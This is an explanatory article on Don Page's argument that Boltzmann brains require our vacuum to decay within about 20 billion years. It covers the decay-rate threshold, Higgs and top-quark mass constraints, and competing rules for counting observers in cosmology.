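# Don Page's argument that Boltzmann brains imply our universe will decay soon

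## Boltzmann brains and the problem of a universe that lasts too long

Don Page, a physicist at the University of Alberta, argued in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006) that if cosmic expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, and empty space has a constant chance of decaying, then our universe has a half-life of less than about 19 billion years from today. If it lasted much longer, he reasoned, observers that form by random fluctuation would vastly outnumber those that evolved, and observations as orderly as ours would be highly untypical. Page offered this as a conditional suggestion and listed several problems with it, but wrote that "it is not obvious to me that it really is wrong".

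A Boltzmann brain is a freak observer, perhaps only a brain with false memories, that forms by a rare random fluctuation instead of by evolution. Ordinary observers evolved after a hot big bang, as we believe we did. Nobody has seen a Boltzmann brain or expects to, but they matter to cosmologists because the simplest account of the universe's future seems to imply an unlimited number of them.

### How empty space gets a temperature

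In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Whatever causes this is called dark energy, and the simplest explanation for it is a cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that stays the same as space expands. Matter thins out during the expansion, so dark energy's share of the total grows. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, put the density of dark energy at about three times the present density of matter, and expect it to dominate completely in another ten billion years or so.

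From then on the universe is approximately de Sitter space, the empty, exponentially expanding universe that a positive cosmological constant $\Lambda$ eventually produces. The expansion is exponential because the energy density, which sets the expansion rate, is constant. The final rate is $H_\Lambda = \sqrt{\Lambda/3}$, which Page takes to be about 1/(16 billion years). Every 16 billion years, distances between far-apart galaxies will grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and volumes by $e^3$ (about 20).

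Such a space has a horizon. Light from far enough away never arrives, since the space in between grows too fast for it to cross. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking showed that the horizon of a black hole gives off heat radiation, and soon afterwards he and Gary Gibbons showed that the horizon of de Sitter space does the same. A detector floating there would register a temperature

$$T = \frac{\hbar H_\Lambda}{2\pi k},$$

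where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. For the measured dark energy this comes to $2.3\times10^{-30}$ kelvin, which is cold by any standard but is not zero.

Without that temperature, space would empty out and nothing more would happen. Carroll (2017) points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that the temperature makes the far future resemble a sealed box of gas in equilibrium, which fluctuates, though he doubts that the final vacuum really fluctuates in the relevant sense. The chance of a thermal fluctuation falls exponentially with its energy, so an object of mass $M$ appears at a rate of roughly $e^{-Mc^2/kT}$. For a one-kilogram brain, the exponent is about $-10^{69}$.

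This is a rate per unit of 4-volume, or spacetime volume, which is spatial volume added up over time. A cubic metre that lasts ten seconds has twice the 4-volume of one that lasts five. The choice of units makes no practical difference here, because even multiplying $e^{-10^{69}}$ by $10^{100}$ only reduces the $10^{69}$ in the exponent by about 230. The rate is extremely small, but the argument only requires that it be above zero, which it is.

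### Boltzmann's suggestion and its return

The idea dates to the 1890s, when Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained heat by the random motion of particles, suggested that the universe as a whole might be dead and uniform, and that our world might be a rare region that had fluctuated away from that state. He credited the idea to his former assistant, Dr. Schuetz.

Carroll explains why it fails. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system look alike from outside, and far more arrangements are disordered than ordered. A fluctuation that lowers the entropy by $\Delta S$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-\Delta S}$, so small departures from equilibrium are exponentially more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that if our world were a fluctuation, we should expect it to be as disordered as the existence of mathematical physicists permits, yet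 it is plainly far more ordered than that. Richard Feynman made the same point to his first-year students, telling them that if our order were due to a fluctuation, we should find disorder wherever we looked for the first time.

The discovery of cosmic acceleration revived this problem. In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002), Dyson, Kleban and Susskind treated everything inside the de Sitter horizon as a closed system with a finite entropy of about $10^{120}$. Given enough time, such a system fluctuates into every state available to it, including livable worlds. Most of those worlds would not look like ours. One of their examples is a universe with our stars and chemical elements but with background radiation at 10 kelvin instead of 2.7. No normal history could produce such a universe, because the extra heat would have destroyed the atomic nuclei early on, but fluctuations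 would produce far more such worlds than worlds with a proper big bang. They concluded that there may be no true cosmological constant.

Two years later, in *Can the universe afford inflation?*, Albrecht and Sorbo followed this reasoning to its conclusion, which they discussed under the name "Boltzmann's Brain". The likeliest fluctuation consistent with everything you know is your brain alone, with its memories of telescope images, appearing out of chaos and immediately dissolving back into it. They also thought that inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, might solve this problem, because one inflating region produces a great many brains at once, along with bodies and planets.

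Page's version of the problem is harder to solve this way. He grants that the big bang happened and that we evolved after it. But in the future, fluctuations have unlimited time to produce as many observers as evolution did.

### Counting inside a comoving volume

Page compares the two kinds of observer by counting them in a comoving volume, a region that expands with the universe so that it keeps following the same matter. Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, describes it as the growing volume occupied by a fixed set of galaxies and whatever particles they eventually decay into.

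Such a region contains a limited amount of matter and therefore a limited number of stars, all of which eventually burn out. If ordinary observers need stars, or at least cannot outlive them indefinitely, the region will only ever contain a finite number of ordinary observers. But the expected number of Boltzmann brains is their rate per unit 4-volume multiplied by the 4-volume available, and in de Sitter space the 4-volume of a comoving region grows as $e^{3H_\Lambda t}$. If the expansion lasts forever, the expected number grows without limit, however small the rate.

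The exact number of ordinary observers hardly affects the outcome. Carroll compares two toy universes of the same size, one that lasts about as long as ours has so far and one that lasts $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds. He lets the number of ordinary observers be anything from $10^{11}$ (roughly the number of people who have ever lived) to $10^{124}$. The short universe has essentially no Boltzmann brains, and the long one has about $e^{10^{122}}$. Ratios in this subject are nearly always close to zero or extremely large, so the vagueness of the term "observer" matters less than it otherwise would.

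Space might not last, though, because our vacuum may not be the state of lowest energy. If it isn't, it can undergo vacuum decay, in which quantum tunnelling turns a tiny patch into lower-energy space. The patch becomes a bubble that grows at nearly the speed of light and destroys what it meets. Page calls the decay rate $A$, for annihilation, and defines it as the expected number of such bubbles per unit of 4-volume. If $A$ is large enough, the bubbles keep the 4-volume of a comoving region finite on average, so the average number of Boltzmann brains in it is finite too.

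If $A$ is too small, the space between the bubbles grows faster than the bubbles can consume it, and the total volume grows forever. This is called eternal inflation, and many cosmologists think the inflation before our big bang was of this kind. New regions like ours keep forming in such a universe, so the number of ordinary observers is infinite too, and the simple count no longer works.

The ratio of two infinite totals depends on how one counts. Half of the whole numbers are even when they are listed in their usual order. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the even share approaches a third, although no number is missing. Cosmologists need a rule, called a measure, for comparing infinite numbers of observers or events, and they have not agreed on one. Page (2006), in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, ranks this measure problem among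 the most important challenges in theoretical cosmology. He counts within a single comoving volume, which is one of several candidate rules, and the limit of about 20 billion years depends on that choice.

### Why our orderly observations count as evidence

Even if Boltzmann brains enormously outnumber us, they would exist in the far future, so Page needs a further assumption to draw a conclusion about the universe from their number. This assumption, called typicality, is that we should reason as if our observations were drawn at random from all observations of some class. Page states this step most clearly in *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* (2006), as a comparison of likelihoods. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to what we observe. An observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of their likelihoods.

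Suppose two theories, Short and Long, both contain 1,000 orderly observations by ordinary observers. Short contains no others, while Long also contains a trillion observations by Boltzmann brains. Suppose only one in a million of these is orderly, since there are far more ways for an observation to be jumbled than to make sense.

Under Short, an observation drawn at random is certain to be orderly. Under Long, the probability is about one in a million, because only 1,001,000 of slightly more than a trillion observations are orderly. Even someone who began 99 per cent sure of Long would, after observing an orderly world, end with odds of about 10,000 to 1 against Long.

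In general, with $N_o$ ordinary observations, $N_B$ observations by Boltzmann brains, and a fraction $f$ of the latter orderly,

$$P(\text{orderly}) = \frac{N_o + f N_B}{N_o + N_B}.$$

As $N_B$ grows without limit, this tends to $f$ rather than zero, because a few Boltzmann brains have orderly experiences by luck. In the example, they supply a million of the 1,001,000 orderly experiences. The share of observations that belong to ordinary observers does go to zero.

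The argument therefore depends on how small $f$ is, and $f$ shrinks as we take more of our experience into account. Page (2006), in *Susskind's Challenge to the Hartle-Hawking No-Boundary Proposal and Possible Resolutions*, guesses that for an observation with 1,000 ordered bits of information the fraction would be on the order of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. A factor that small outweighs any ordinary preference for one theory over another.

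Narrowing the class does not help much. Page considers a class restricted to scientists who measure how galaxies cluster. Only a tiny fraction of Boltzmann brains would have the experience of making such a measurement, but if there are enough Boltzmann brains, that fraction would still make up nearly the whole class. Nearly all their "measurements" would be noise, so the neat pattern that real astronomers find would again be very improbable.

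Page weighs theories by the proportion of observations that are like ours, not by whether such an observation occurs somewhere, because in a large enough universe nearly every possible observation occurs somewhere. Under the second rule, every theory that predicts such a universe would have a likelihood close to one, and we could no longer use observations to choose between them. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki still reject his use of typicality.

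De Simone and colleagues argue that in a universe with endless Boltzmann brains, an ordinary observer shares her exact memories and thoughts with a vast number of them. If, for all she knows, she could be any one of these observers, she should expect her next observation to be incoherent. That prediction fails, because a second later she still sees the same room.

### The first limit: about $10^{60}$ years

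Page (2005), in *The Lifetime of the Universe*, turned this reasoning into a number. He assumed that a human observation needs, at the least, a one-kilogram brain that lasts for a tenth of a second. He did not use the thermal rate. Quantum theory also allows matter to appear for a moment as a fluctuation of the vacuum, and Page estimated the suppression from the action, here the energy of the brain multiplied by the time it lasts:

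$$\frac{E\,\Delta t}{\hbar} \sim \frac{(1\ \text{kg})(3\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s})^2(0.1\ \text{s})}{10^{-34}\ \text{J s}} \sim 10^{50}.$$

The rate of such brains per unit of 4-volume is then about $e^{-10^{50}}$.

To find the 4-volume at which Boltzmann brain observations would outnumber ours, Page estimated that humans have made about $10^{21}$ observations so far, or $e^{48}$, from $10^{11}$ people who each make ten observations a second for $10^9$ seconds. The size of the brain in fundamental units contributes another factor of $e^{331}$, so the 4-volume needed is $e^{48+331+10^{50}}$, which is effectively $e^{10^{50}}$. Including a trillion other civilisations like ours would only raise the 48 to 76.

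The last step is to convert 4-volume into time. With exponential expansion the 4-volume grows as $e^{3H_\Lambda t}$, so it reaches $e^{10^{50}}$ when $3H_\Lambda t = 10^{50}$. Since $1/(3H_\Lambda)$ is about 5.4 billion years, this happens after roughly $10^{60}$ years. If the dark energy faded and the expansion slowed to a power of time, reaching the same 4-volume would take around $e^{10^{50}}$ years. Page predicted that the universe, at least in a form that permits observers, will not last beyond whichever of these times applies.

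He later thought his estimate of $10^{50}$ was too cautious. A brain in the right state might need to exist for only an instant, provided that its matter separates by its own width, say 30 centimetres, from the antimatter created with it. That reduces the action to $10^{42}$ and the time to takeover to about $10^{52}$ years. The table compares these two estimates with the thermal one, whose date is calculated in the same way.

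| Kind of fluctuation | Exponent in the rate | Boltzmann brains take over after |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum fluctuation, momentary brain | $10^{42}$ | about $10^{52}$ years |
| Vacuum fluctuation, brain lasts 0.1 second | $10^{50}$ | about $10^{60}$ years |
| Thermal fluctuation, lasting brain | $10^{69}$ | about $10^{79}$ years |

All of these dates are remote compared with the universe's current age of about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years. They also share an assumption that Page left unstated in 2005, that the universe lasts for a definite time and then ends everywhere at once. Vacuum decay instead happens at random, so some regions escape it for a very long time and keep expanding, which is how a limit of $10^{60}$ years could shrink to about 20 billion.

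## How a constant decay rate gives a limit of about 20 billion years

Page compared two exponentials to calculate how fast the vacuum must decay to keep the expected 4-volume of a comoving region finite.

### The minimum decay rate

A bubble destroys a point in spacetime if it formed anywhere in that point's past light cone, the region from which something moving at the speed of light could have arrived by then. Call the 4-volume of this region $V_4$. The expected number of bubbles in it is $A V_4$. Since bubbles form independently of each other, the probability that none formed there, and that the point survives, is

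$$P = e^{-A V_4}.$$

If the expected number is one, for example, the point has a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

At late times $V_4$ grows steadily, because the radius of the past light cone never exceeds the de Sitter horizon distance, $1/H_\Lambda$. Each extra year therefore adds one year times the volume of a sphere of that radius, $4\pi/(3H_\Lambda^3)$. Multiplying this volume by $A$ gives the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a bubble reaches a point that has survived so far.

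Meanwhile the comoving region is growing as $e^{3H_\Lambda t}$. Its expected surviving volume is its full volume multiplied by the probability of survival:

$$V_{\text{surviving}} \propto \exp\left[\left(3H_\Lambda - \frac{4\pi A}{3H_\Lambda^3}\right)t\right].$$

If the bracket is positive, growth wins and the surviving volume adds up to an infinite 4-volume over time. If it is negative, the surviving volume shrinks exponentially and the total is finite. If it is exactly zero, the surviving volume stays constant, which still adds up to infinity. The total is therefore finite only if

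$$A > A_{\min} = \frac{9H_\Lambda^4}{4\pi}.$$

For $H_\Lambda$ of about 1/(16 billion years), Page gives a minimum decay rate of about $(18 \pm 2\ \text{billion years})^{-4}$. At that rate, an average of one bubble would form over 18 billion years in a cube 18 billion light-years on each side.

Arkani-Hamed, Dubovsky and colleagues (2008) found the same threshold in *(No) Eternal Inflation and Precision Higgs Physics* when they studied whether the present acceleration will go on forever somewhere. They found that it will unless the decay rate reaches $9H_\Lambda^4/(4\pi)$. They add that bubbles already merge into endless clusters at a third of this rate or less, but this doesn't end the acceleration because the space between the clusters keeps growing.

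### Why the rare survivors matter

Suppose the decay rate is half the minimum. In each period of 16 billion years, the volume of a region of space grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, while the chance of survival falls by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. After 100 such periods (1.6 trillion years), the probability that a given point has survived is about $10^{-65}$. But the region has grown by a factor of $10^{130}$, so its expected surviving volume is about $10^{65}$ times its initial volume.

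Decay destroys almost every point in this universe early, but the average surviving volume still grows without limit because the few regions that escape become so large. A fixed end date would remove those regions too, so that date could be as late as $10^{60}$ years from now. Random decay has no such cut-off, so from the beginning it has to destroy volume faster than expansion creates it.

This also explains why the rate at which Boltzmann brains form doesn't affect the answer. An infinite 4-volume contains infinitely many of them at any rate above zero, while a finite one contains practically none unless its size is around $e^{10^{42}}$, even on Page's more generous estimate of the rate. Just above the threshold, the 4-volume is proportional to $1/(A - A_{\min})$, so the details of brain formation would matter only if $A$ matched $A_{\min}$ to about one part in $e^{10^{42}}$.

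### The half-life

Page's limit of about 20 billion years is a half-life, the time from now until the survival probability falls to half its present value. To find it, he calculated $V_4$ for a universe containing both matter and a cosmological constant. The late-time formula is not enough because matter slowed the expansion for much of the past and the universe has not yet reached its final expansion rate. Page used low, mean and high values for dark energy's share of the total energy density and for the present expansion rate, which is given in kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light-years).

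| Values used | Expansion rate today | Dark energy share | Half-life, at most | Hazard today, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page, low | 64 | 0.68 | 19.0 billion years | 1 in 96 billion per year |
| Page, mean | 72 | 0.72 | 15.7 billion years | 1 in 70 billion per year |
| Page, high | 80 | 0.76 | 13.1 billion years | 1 in 51 billion per year |
| Recalculated | 67.4 | 0.685 | about 18 billion years | about 1 in 88 billion per year |

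The last row is a new calculation with Page's formulas. It uses the expansion rate from *Is our vacuum global in a 331 model with three triplets?* (2025), a paper on vacuum stability, and a standard recent value for the dark energy share. The resulting minimum decay rate is about $(19\ \text{billion years})^{-4}$, so two decades of better measurements have hardly changed the limit.

All these half-lives assume that $A$ is at its minimum, and a higher rate would shorten them. The low values give the longest half-life because a lower decay rate is enough to offset slower expansion.

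With those low values, our part of the universe had a 96 per cent chance of surviving until today. Our existence is therefore very weak evidence against a decay rate near the minimum.

Page converts today's hazard into a death rate. Nearly 7 billion people lived on Earth when he wrote, so a hazard of 1 in 96 billion per year gives an expected toll of "about 7 persons per century". This average reflects a chance of about one in a billion per century that the bubble would kill all 7 billion people. With today's population of over 8 billion and the recalculated hazard, the expected toll is about nine people per century.

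The hazard will increase because our past light cone is still gaining 4-volume much more slowly than it eventually will. With Page's low values, the hazard rises about 15-fold, to 1 in 6.2 billion per year. If it stayed at its present level, the half-life would be 67 billion years instead of 19. Once it levels off, the survival probability halves every 4.3 billion years.

### Why no one would see it coming

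The bubble's wall travels so close to the speed of light that light from the bubble hardly gets ahead of it, so anyone watching the sky would see nothing unusual until the wall arrived. Page calls this death "the most humanely possible execution" because the wall would destroy a person faster than pain signals could reach the brain and would leave no survivors to grieve.

Astronomers therefore can't test the idea by looking for bubbles. Waiting wouldn't settle it either. In the many-worlds version of quantum theory, which Page favours, some branches of the universe survive to any given date, so some observers would always remain. But anyone alive hundreds of billions of years from now would still have good statistical reasons to doubt him. For now, evidence could come only from particle physics, where physicists might find a process that makes the vacuum decay at the required rate.

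### How narrow the allowed range is

The decay rate also has an upper limit, because we are here 14 billion years after the big bang. Page puts it at roughly 1,000 times the minimum. With his mean cosmological values, a rate that high would give the universe a half-life of 86 million years from now, and a chance of less than $4\times10^{-13}$ of having lasted until today. Page gives less weight to this low chance of survival, since observers need billions of years to evolve and could only find themselves in a region that had lasted that long. Our arriving so late would be stranger, because nearly all observers in a universe disappearing that quickly should live as early as they can, and he knows of no reason why we could not have appeared a few billion years sooner.

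Arkani-Hamed and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires that the universe had at least a 5 per cent chance of surviving until now. The decay rate can then be no more than about 50 times the minimum.

Page's range of decay rates spans a factor of 1,000, which is narrow because tunnelling rates depend exponentially on the underlying physics. In Planck units, which set the basic constants of gravity, relativity and quantum theory to one, the range runs from $e^{-562.5}$ to $e^{-555.6}$, so the exponent can vary by only about 1.2 per cent.

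Page worked through one example, using a decay rate that Ceresole and colleagues had calculated for a class of string theory models. In these models it depends mainly on the mass of the gravitino, a hypothetical partner of the particle that carries gravity:

$$A \sim \exp\left(-\frac{\pi}{4\mu^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the gravitino mass in Planck units, adjusted by a factor that depends on the depths of two lower-energy states. Because the exponent depends on the square of the mass, a range of 1.2 per cent in the exponent corresponds to a range of 0.6 per cent in the mass, from $4.562\times10^{17}$ to $4.590\times10^{17}$ GeV. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is slightly more than the mass of a proton.) This prediction is precise, but it won't be tested soon because the mass is more than ten trillion times the energy of any existing collider.

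Page himself pointed out that the narrow range is a problem for his proposal. The requirement that observers exist can explain why the decay rate is not much higher, but ordinary observers would evolve just as well if it were far lower, even though Boltzmann brains would later outnumber them. String theory doesn't obviously favour a high rate either. The only well-established constraint Page found there is that a de Sitter vacuum must decay within roughly $e^{10^{122}}$ years. It is hard to see why the rate would be high enough to meet the minimum his argument requires, yet exceed it by less than a factor of 1,000.

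Even if the vacuum here decays fast enough, a larger multiverse could contain other regions where it decays too slowly, and the Boltzmann brains in those regions could far outnumber the ordinary observers in ours. In *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe*, Page (2009) later looked for a way of counting observations that would favour fast decay, though he remained sceptical of it.

### Decay through the Higgs field

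Experiments can test one possible decay mechanism, which involves the Higgs field. This field gives elementary particles their masses and has a non-zero value even in empty space. At very large field values, its energy depends on $\lambda$, the strength with which the field interacts with itself, and $\lambda$ changes with the energy scale. The top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, lowers $\lambda$. If the top quark is heavy enough, $\lambda$ becomes negative at high energies, and the field then has a lower-energy state into which our vacuum can tunnel. Physicists call such a vacuum metastable.

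Boddy and Carroll (2013), in *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us*, give the tunnelling rate per unit of 4-volume, leaving out smaller corrections, as

$$\Gamma \approx \frac{1}{R^4}\exp\left(-\frac{8\pi^2}{3|\lambda|}\right),$$

where $R$ is the size of the bubble when it forms. For bubbles of the size that Arkani-Hamed and colleagues expect, this matches Page's minimum when $\lambda$ is about $-0.048$. Moving $\lambda$ just 10 per cent closer to zero would lower the rate by a factor of about $10^{26}$.

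Before the discovery of the Higgs boson, Arkani-Hamed and colleagues calculated that present inflation would not be eternal if the boson's mass was below about 109 GeV, with a theoretical error of about 3 GeV. Searches had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV, but given the uncertainty in the top quark's mass, present inflation might still not be eternal. The range of Higgs masses for which our universe would decay fast enough, but would probably not have decayed already, was only 0.2 GeV wide.

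The Higgs boson turned out to have a mass of about 125.7 GeV, so Boddy and Carroll reversed the calculation to find how heavy the top quark would have to be. Their answer was about 178 GeV, with a theoretical error of 1.2 GeV. The consensus measurement at the time was $173.20 \pm 0.87$ GeV, which was 5.6 standard deviations too low.

They saw a possible way out because calculations of vacuum stability use the pole mass, a theoretical definition of the top quark's mass, and collider experiments do not measure exactly that quantity. The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider had determined the pole mass less directly, as 176.7 GeV with an error of more than 3 GeV. Carroll (2013), in *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, wrote that they were predicting either a top quark of 178 GeV or some new physics that destabilises the vacuum, unless a better understanding of the measure problem removed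 the difficulty. He added that he would bet on the consensus value himself.

### What the measurements now say

He would have won the bet. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, reports a mass of $172.52 \pm 0.33$ GeV from 15 measurements by its two largest experiments. Estimates of the pole mass have not moved towards 178 GeV either. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) reviews several estimates of the pole mass based on the rate at which colliders produce top quarks.

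| Quantity | Top quark mass (GeV) |
|---|---|
| Direct measurements, combined | $172.52 \pm 0.33$ |
| Pole mass, average from production rates | $172.1 \pm 0.6$ |
| Pole mass, later CMS analysis | $170.5 \pm 0.8$ |
| Pole mass, global fit by Ball and colleagues | $172.81 \pm 0.26$ |
| Highest pole mass for a completely stable vacuum | $171.53 \pm 0.42$ |
| Pole mass needed for Page's minimum decay rate | about $178.0 \pm 1.2$ |

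The last figure comes from Boddy and Carroll's formula with a newer value for the strength of the strong nuclear force, 0.1180, which appears in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026). The combined direct measurement falls short by 5.5 GeV, more than four times the combined uncertainty. According to Baer and Barger, the directly measured mass and the pole mass differ by only 0.6 to 0.9 GeV, far too little to account for the shortfall.

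The threshold may be somewhat lower. According to the Particle Data Group (2025), which compiles reference values for particle physics, the vacuum becomes unstable if the top quark's mass is above 176 GeV. Even then, the measured mass would be below the threshold by about ten times its measurement error.

Physicists still dispute whether the vacuum can decay through the Higgs field at all, since the measured masses lie close to the limit for complete stability. If it can, the decay will take a very long time. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, calculated a lifetime of $10^{161}$ years, with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds $10^{65}$ years. A correction in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) reduced this estimate only slightly.

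In Page's argument, a vacuum that lasts $10^{161}$ years is no better than one that lasts forever. In both cases the decay rate is far below the threshold, so the surviving 4-volume of a comoving region is infinite.

These lifetimes depend on the assumption that the Standard Model, the current theory of known particles, holds at energies far beyond anything tested. Many physicists doubt that it does. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of experts, respondents agreed in 14 of the 20 written explanations that the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum, but added that the theory is probably wrong or likely to change, especially at such energies. Some respondents suspected that unknown physics makes the vacuum stable.

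Unknown physics could also make the vacuum less stable. Boddy and Carroll mention heavy neutrinos and a fourth family of quarks, which could destabilise the Higgs field, and Arkani-Hamed and colleagues note that the vacuum might decay through a process that doesn't involve the Higgs. The top quark measurements therefore don't refute Page's suggestion, but they do remove the one known mechanism that might have supported it. Any replacement would have to produce a decay rate within the same narrow range.

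## How the result depends on the rule for counting observers

No known process makes the vacuum decay as fast as Page's argument requires. This requirement comes from his rule of counting both ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains inside one comoving volume. Other rules, applied to the same physics, allow our vacuum to last about $e^{10^{69}}$ years or set no limit on its lifetime.

Page defended his rule by arguing that it gives the right answer for any universe of finite size. Such a universe consists of a finite number of comoving regions. If each region contains, on average, a thousand Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer, then the whole universe has the same ratio, whether there are ten regions or $10^{100}$. He assumed that the ratio also holds when space is infinite, and conceded that this step might be wrong.

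Page also had to decide when to stop counting. Even inside one comoving region, there is a minute chance (he suggested a rate of perhaps $10^{-10^{122}}$) that space will tunnel back into inflation and produce infinitely many new ordinary observers. Both totals would then be infinite again. Page stopped the count before tunneling becomes likely, a choice he called ad hoc.

### Counting only what one observer can reach

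Bousso and Freivogel (2006), in *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse*, accepted Page's calculation but drew a different conclusion. String theory seems to allow an enormous number of vacua, perhaps $10^{500}$, known as the landscape. Page had recognised that Boltzmann brains in slowly decaying vacua elsewhere could far outnumber the ordinary observers in ours, so under his rule every vacuum in which observers can exist would have to decay about as fast as it expands. In one simple model of the landscape, a vacuum like ours has a lifetime of about $e^{10^{10}}$, which would have to fall to about $e^{10^3}$. Bousso and Freivogel thought it more likely that the rule for counting observers was wrong.

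They preferred a rule that Bousso had proposed a few months earlier, which was to count only observers within a causal diamond. A causal diamond is defined by two points, one early and one late, on a worldline, the path of a single object through spacetime. It contains only the events that a signal from the early point could reach and from which a signal could still return to the late point. In our far future this region is the inside of the de Sitter horizon, a sphere with a radius of about 16 billion light-years.

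The sphere stays the same size, and this changes the result. A comoving region outgrows any bubble that forms late, so bubbles must destroy it early or not at all. A single bubble can fill the causal diamond at any date. The vacuum therefore only has to decay before the first Boltzmann brain is likely to appear:

$$t_{\text{decay}} < t_{\text{BB}} \sim e^{ER},$$

where $E$ is the energy of the brain and $R$ is the radius of the horizon, in units that set $\hbar$ and the speed of light to one. For a one-kilogram brain in our universe, the exponent in ordinary units is

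$$\frac{McR}{\hbar} \approx \frac{(1\ \text{kg})(3\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s})(1.5\times10^{26}\ \text{m})}{1.05\times10^{-34}\ \text{J s}} \approx 4\times10^{68}.$$

This is a new calculation from their formula, with Page's value for the expansion rate. They leave out a factor of $2\pi$ in the de Sitter temperature, and restoring it gives about $3\times10^{69}$, which matches the thermal estimate given earlier. The longest permitted lifetime thus rises from about 20 billion years to about $e^{10^{69}}$ years. Decay through the Higgs field, with its estimated lifetime of $10^{161}$ years, is far too slow for Page's limit but well within this one, because $10^{161}$ is only $e^{371}$. It would also be within the limit at Page's higher rate for momentary brains, which lowers the limit to about $e^{10^{42}}$ years.

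Page multiplies a region's small chance of surviving decay by the enormous volume it would grow to, while Bousso and Freivogel count only the chance of surviving, since nobody could ever visit the extra space.

Bousso and Freivogel leave out everything beyond the horizon by analogy with black holes. If physicists describe the inside and outside of an evaporating black hole together, the quantum state of the collapsed star seems to exist twice, once in the infalling matter and once in the outgoing radiation. Quantum theory forbids such copying, but no single observer can see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if the description covers only what one observer can reach. Bousso and Freivogel expect the same to hold for the universe as a whole, but nobody has derived their rule from a theory of quantum gravity.

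One drawback of the rule is that its results depend on where the worldline begins. Linde (2006), in *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, worked this out for a model with two vacua. A worldline that starts in a high-energy vacuum and drops into one like ours passes through a big bang, and it will probably meet ordinary observers if the second vacuum then decays quickly enough. A worldline that starts in the low-energy vacuum must jump to the high-energy one before any big bang can happen, and Boltzmann brains form long before that jump. The rule therefore needs a separate theory of how the universe began. De Simone and colleagues find this unattractive, because the late stages of eternal inflation do not otherwise depend on the starting point. Another problem, which Freivogel (2011) points out in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, is that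 a worldline that enters a vacuum with no cosmological constant may last forever, and the count stays finite only because Bousso's rule omits such worldlines.

### Counting everything at one moment

Linde favoured counting observers across the whole multiverse at equal times. Suppose our vacuum expands at a rate $H_1$, and another expands faster, at $H_2$, and occasionally decays into ours. The volume of the faster vacuum grows as $e^{3H_2t}$, and so does the number of new regions like ours that form in it each year. Older regions of our vacuum grow only as $e^{3H_1t}$, so at any late time nearly all the volume of our vacuum is in young regions where stars still burn.

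To turn this into a ratio, let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the volumes of the two vacua, $\Gamma_{21}$ the rate at which the faster one decays into ours, and $\Gamma_B$ the rate at which brains form. In the long run $V_2/V_1$ settles at $3(H_2-H_1)/\Gamma_{21}$. Brains form in proportion to $V_1\Gamma_B$ and new regions in proportion to $V_2\Gamma_{21}$, so

$$\frac{\text{Boltzmann brains}}{\text{ordinary observers}} \approx \frac{V_1\Gamma_B}{V_2\Gamma_{21}} = \frac{\Gamma_B}{3(H_2-H_1)}.$$

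Since $\Gamma_B$ is about $10^{-10^{50}}$, this ratio is negligible for any plausible expansion rates. It does not include the decay rate of our own vacuum, so our vacuum could last forever.

Page replied within weeks that this was a possible rule but not an obviously natural one. He imagined humans who have a youthful phase of 100 years, with frequent and mostly orderly observations, followed by a senile phase of trillions of years, with infrequent and mostly disordered ones. If, to put a number on his example, the population doubles every century, half of all the people ever born are always in their first century, so most observations made at any given time are orderly. But everyone who lives a full life will make mostly disordered observations, because the senile phase lasts so long.

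Both statements are true, which is possible only because the population grows forever. Page found it more natural to count each person's observations regardless of when they occur. The equivalent in cosmology is to count within a single connected region of our vacuum, which brings back the limit of about 20 billion years. He did not insist that this rule was correct, and wrote that it fits our observations worse than Linde's unless the universe is decaying that fast. He wanted to show that the ratio is ambiguous, and said he did not see how to resolve the ambiguity.

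Linde's rule also has trouble matching observation. It uses proper time, the time an ordinary clock would show, and Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, calculated how strongly this favours young regions. The fastest-expanding vacuum may grow substantially in about $10^{-43}$ seconds. At that rate, the multiverse grows by a factor of about $e^{10^{60}}$ in 700 million years, so at the moment of counting there are about that many regions 13 billion years old for every one that is 13.7 billion years old. Even a minute's difference in age makes observers in the younger regions overwhelmingly more typical.

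Under this rule, the most typical observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by fluctuation in the hot early universe and see background radiation far warmer than our 2.7 kelvin. The rule removes freak observers in the distant future but introduces others just after the big bang. Linde and his collaborators tried to repair it, but Freivogel wrote that he could not find a simple, well-defined repair in their work. De Simone and colleagues accept that one version, the stationary measure, avoids both kinds of freak observer, but they object that it favours extreme values for the strength of gravity and for the density variations that grew into galaxies. The values we measure are well within the range that permits life.

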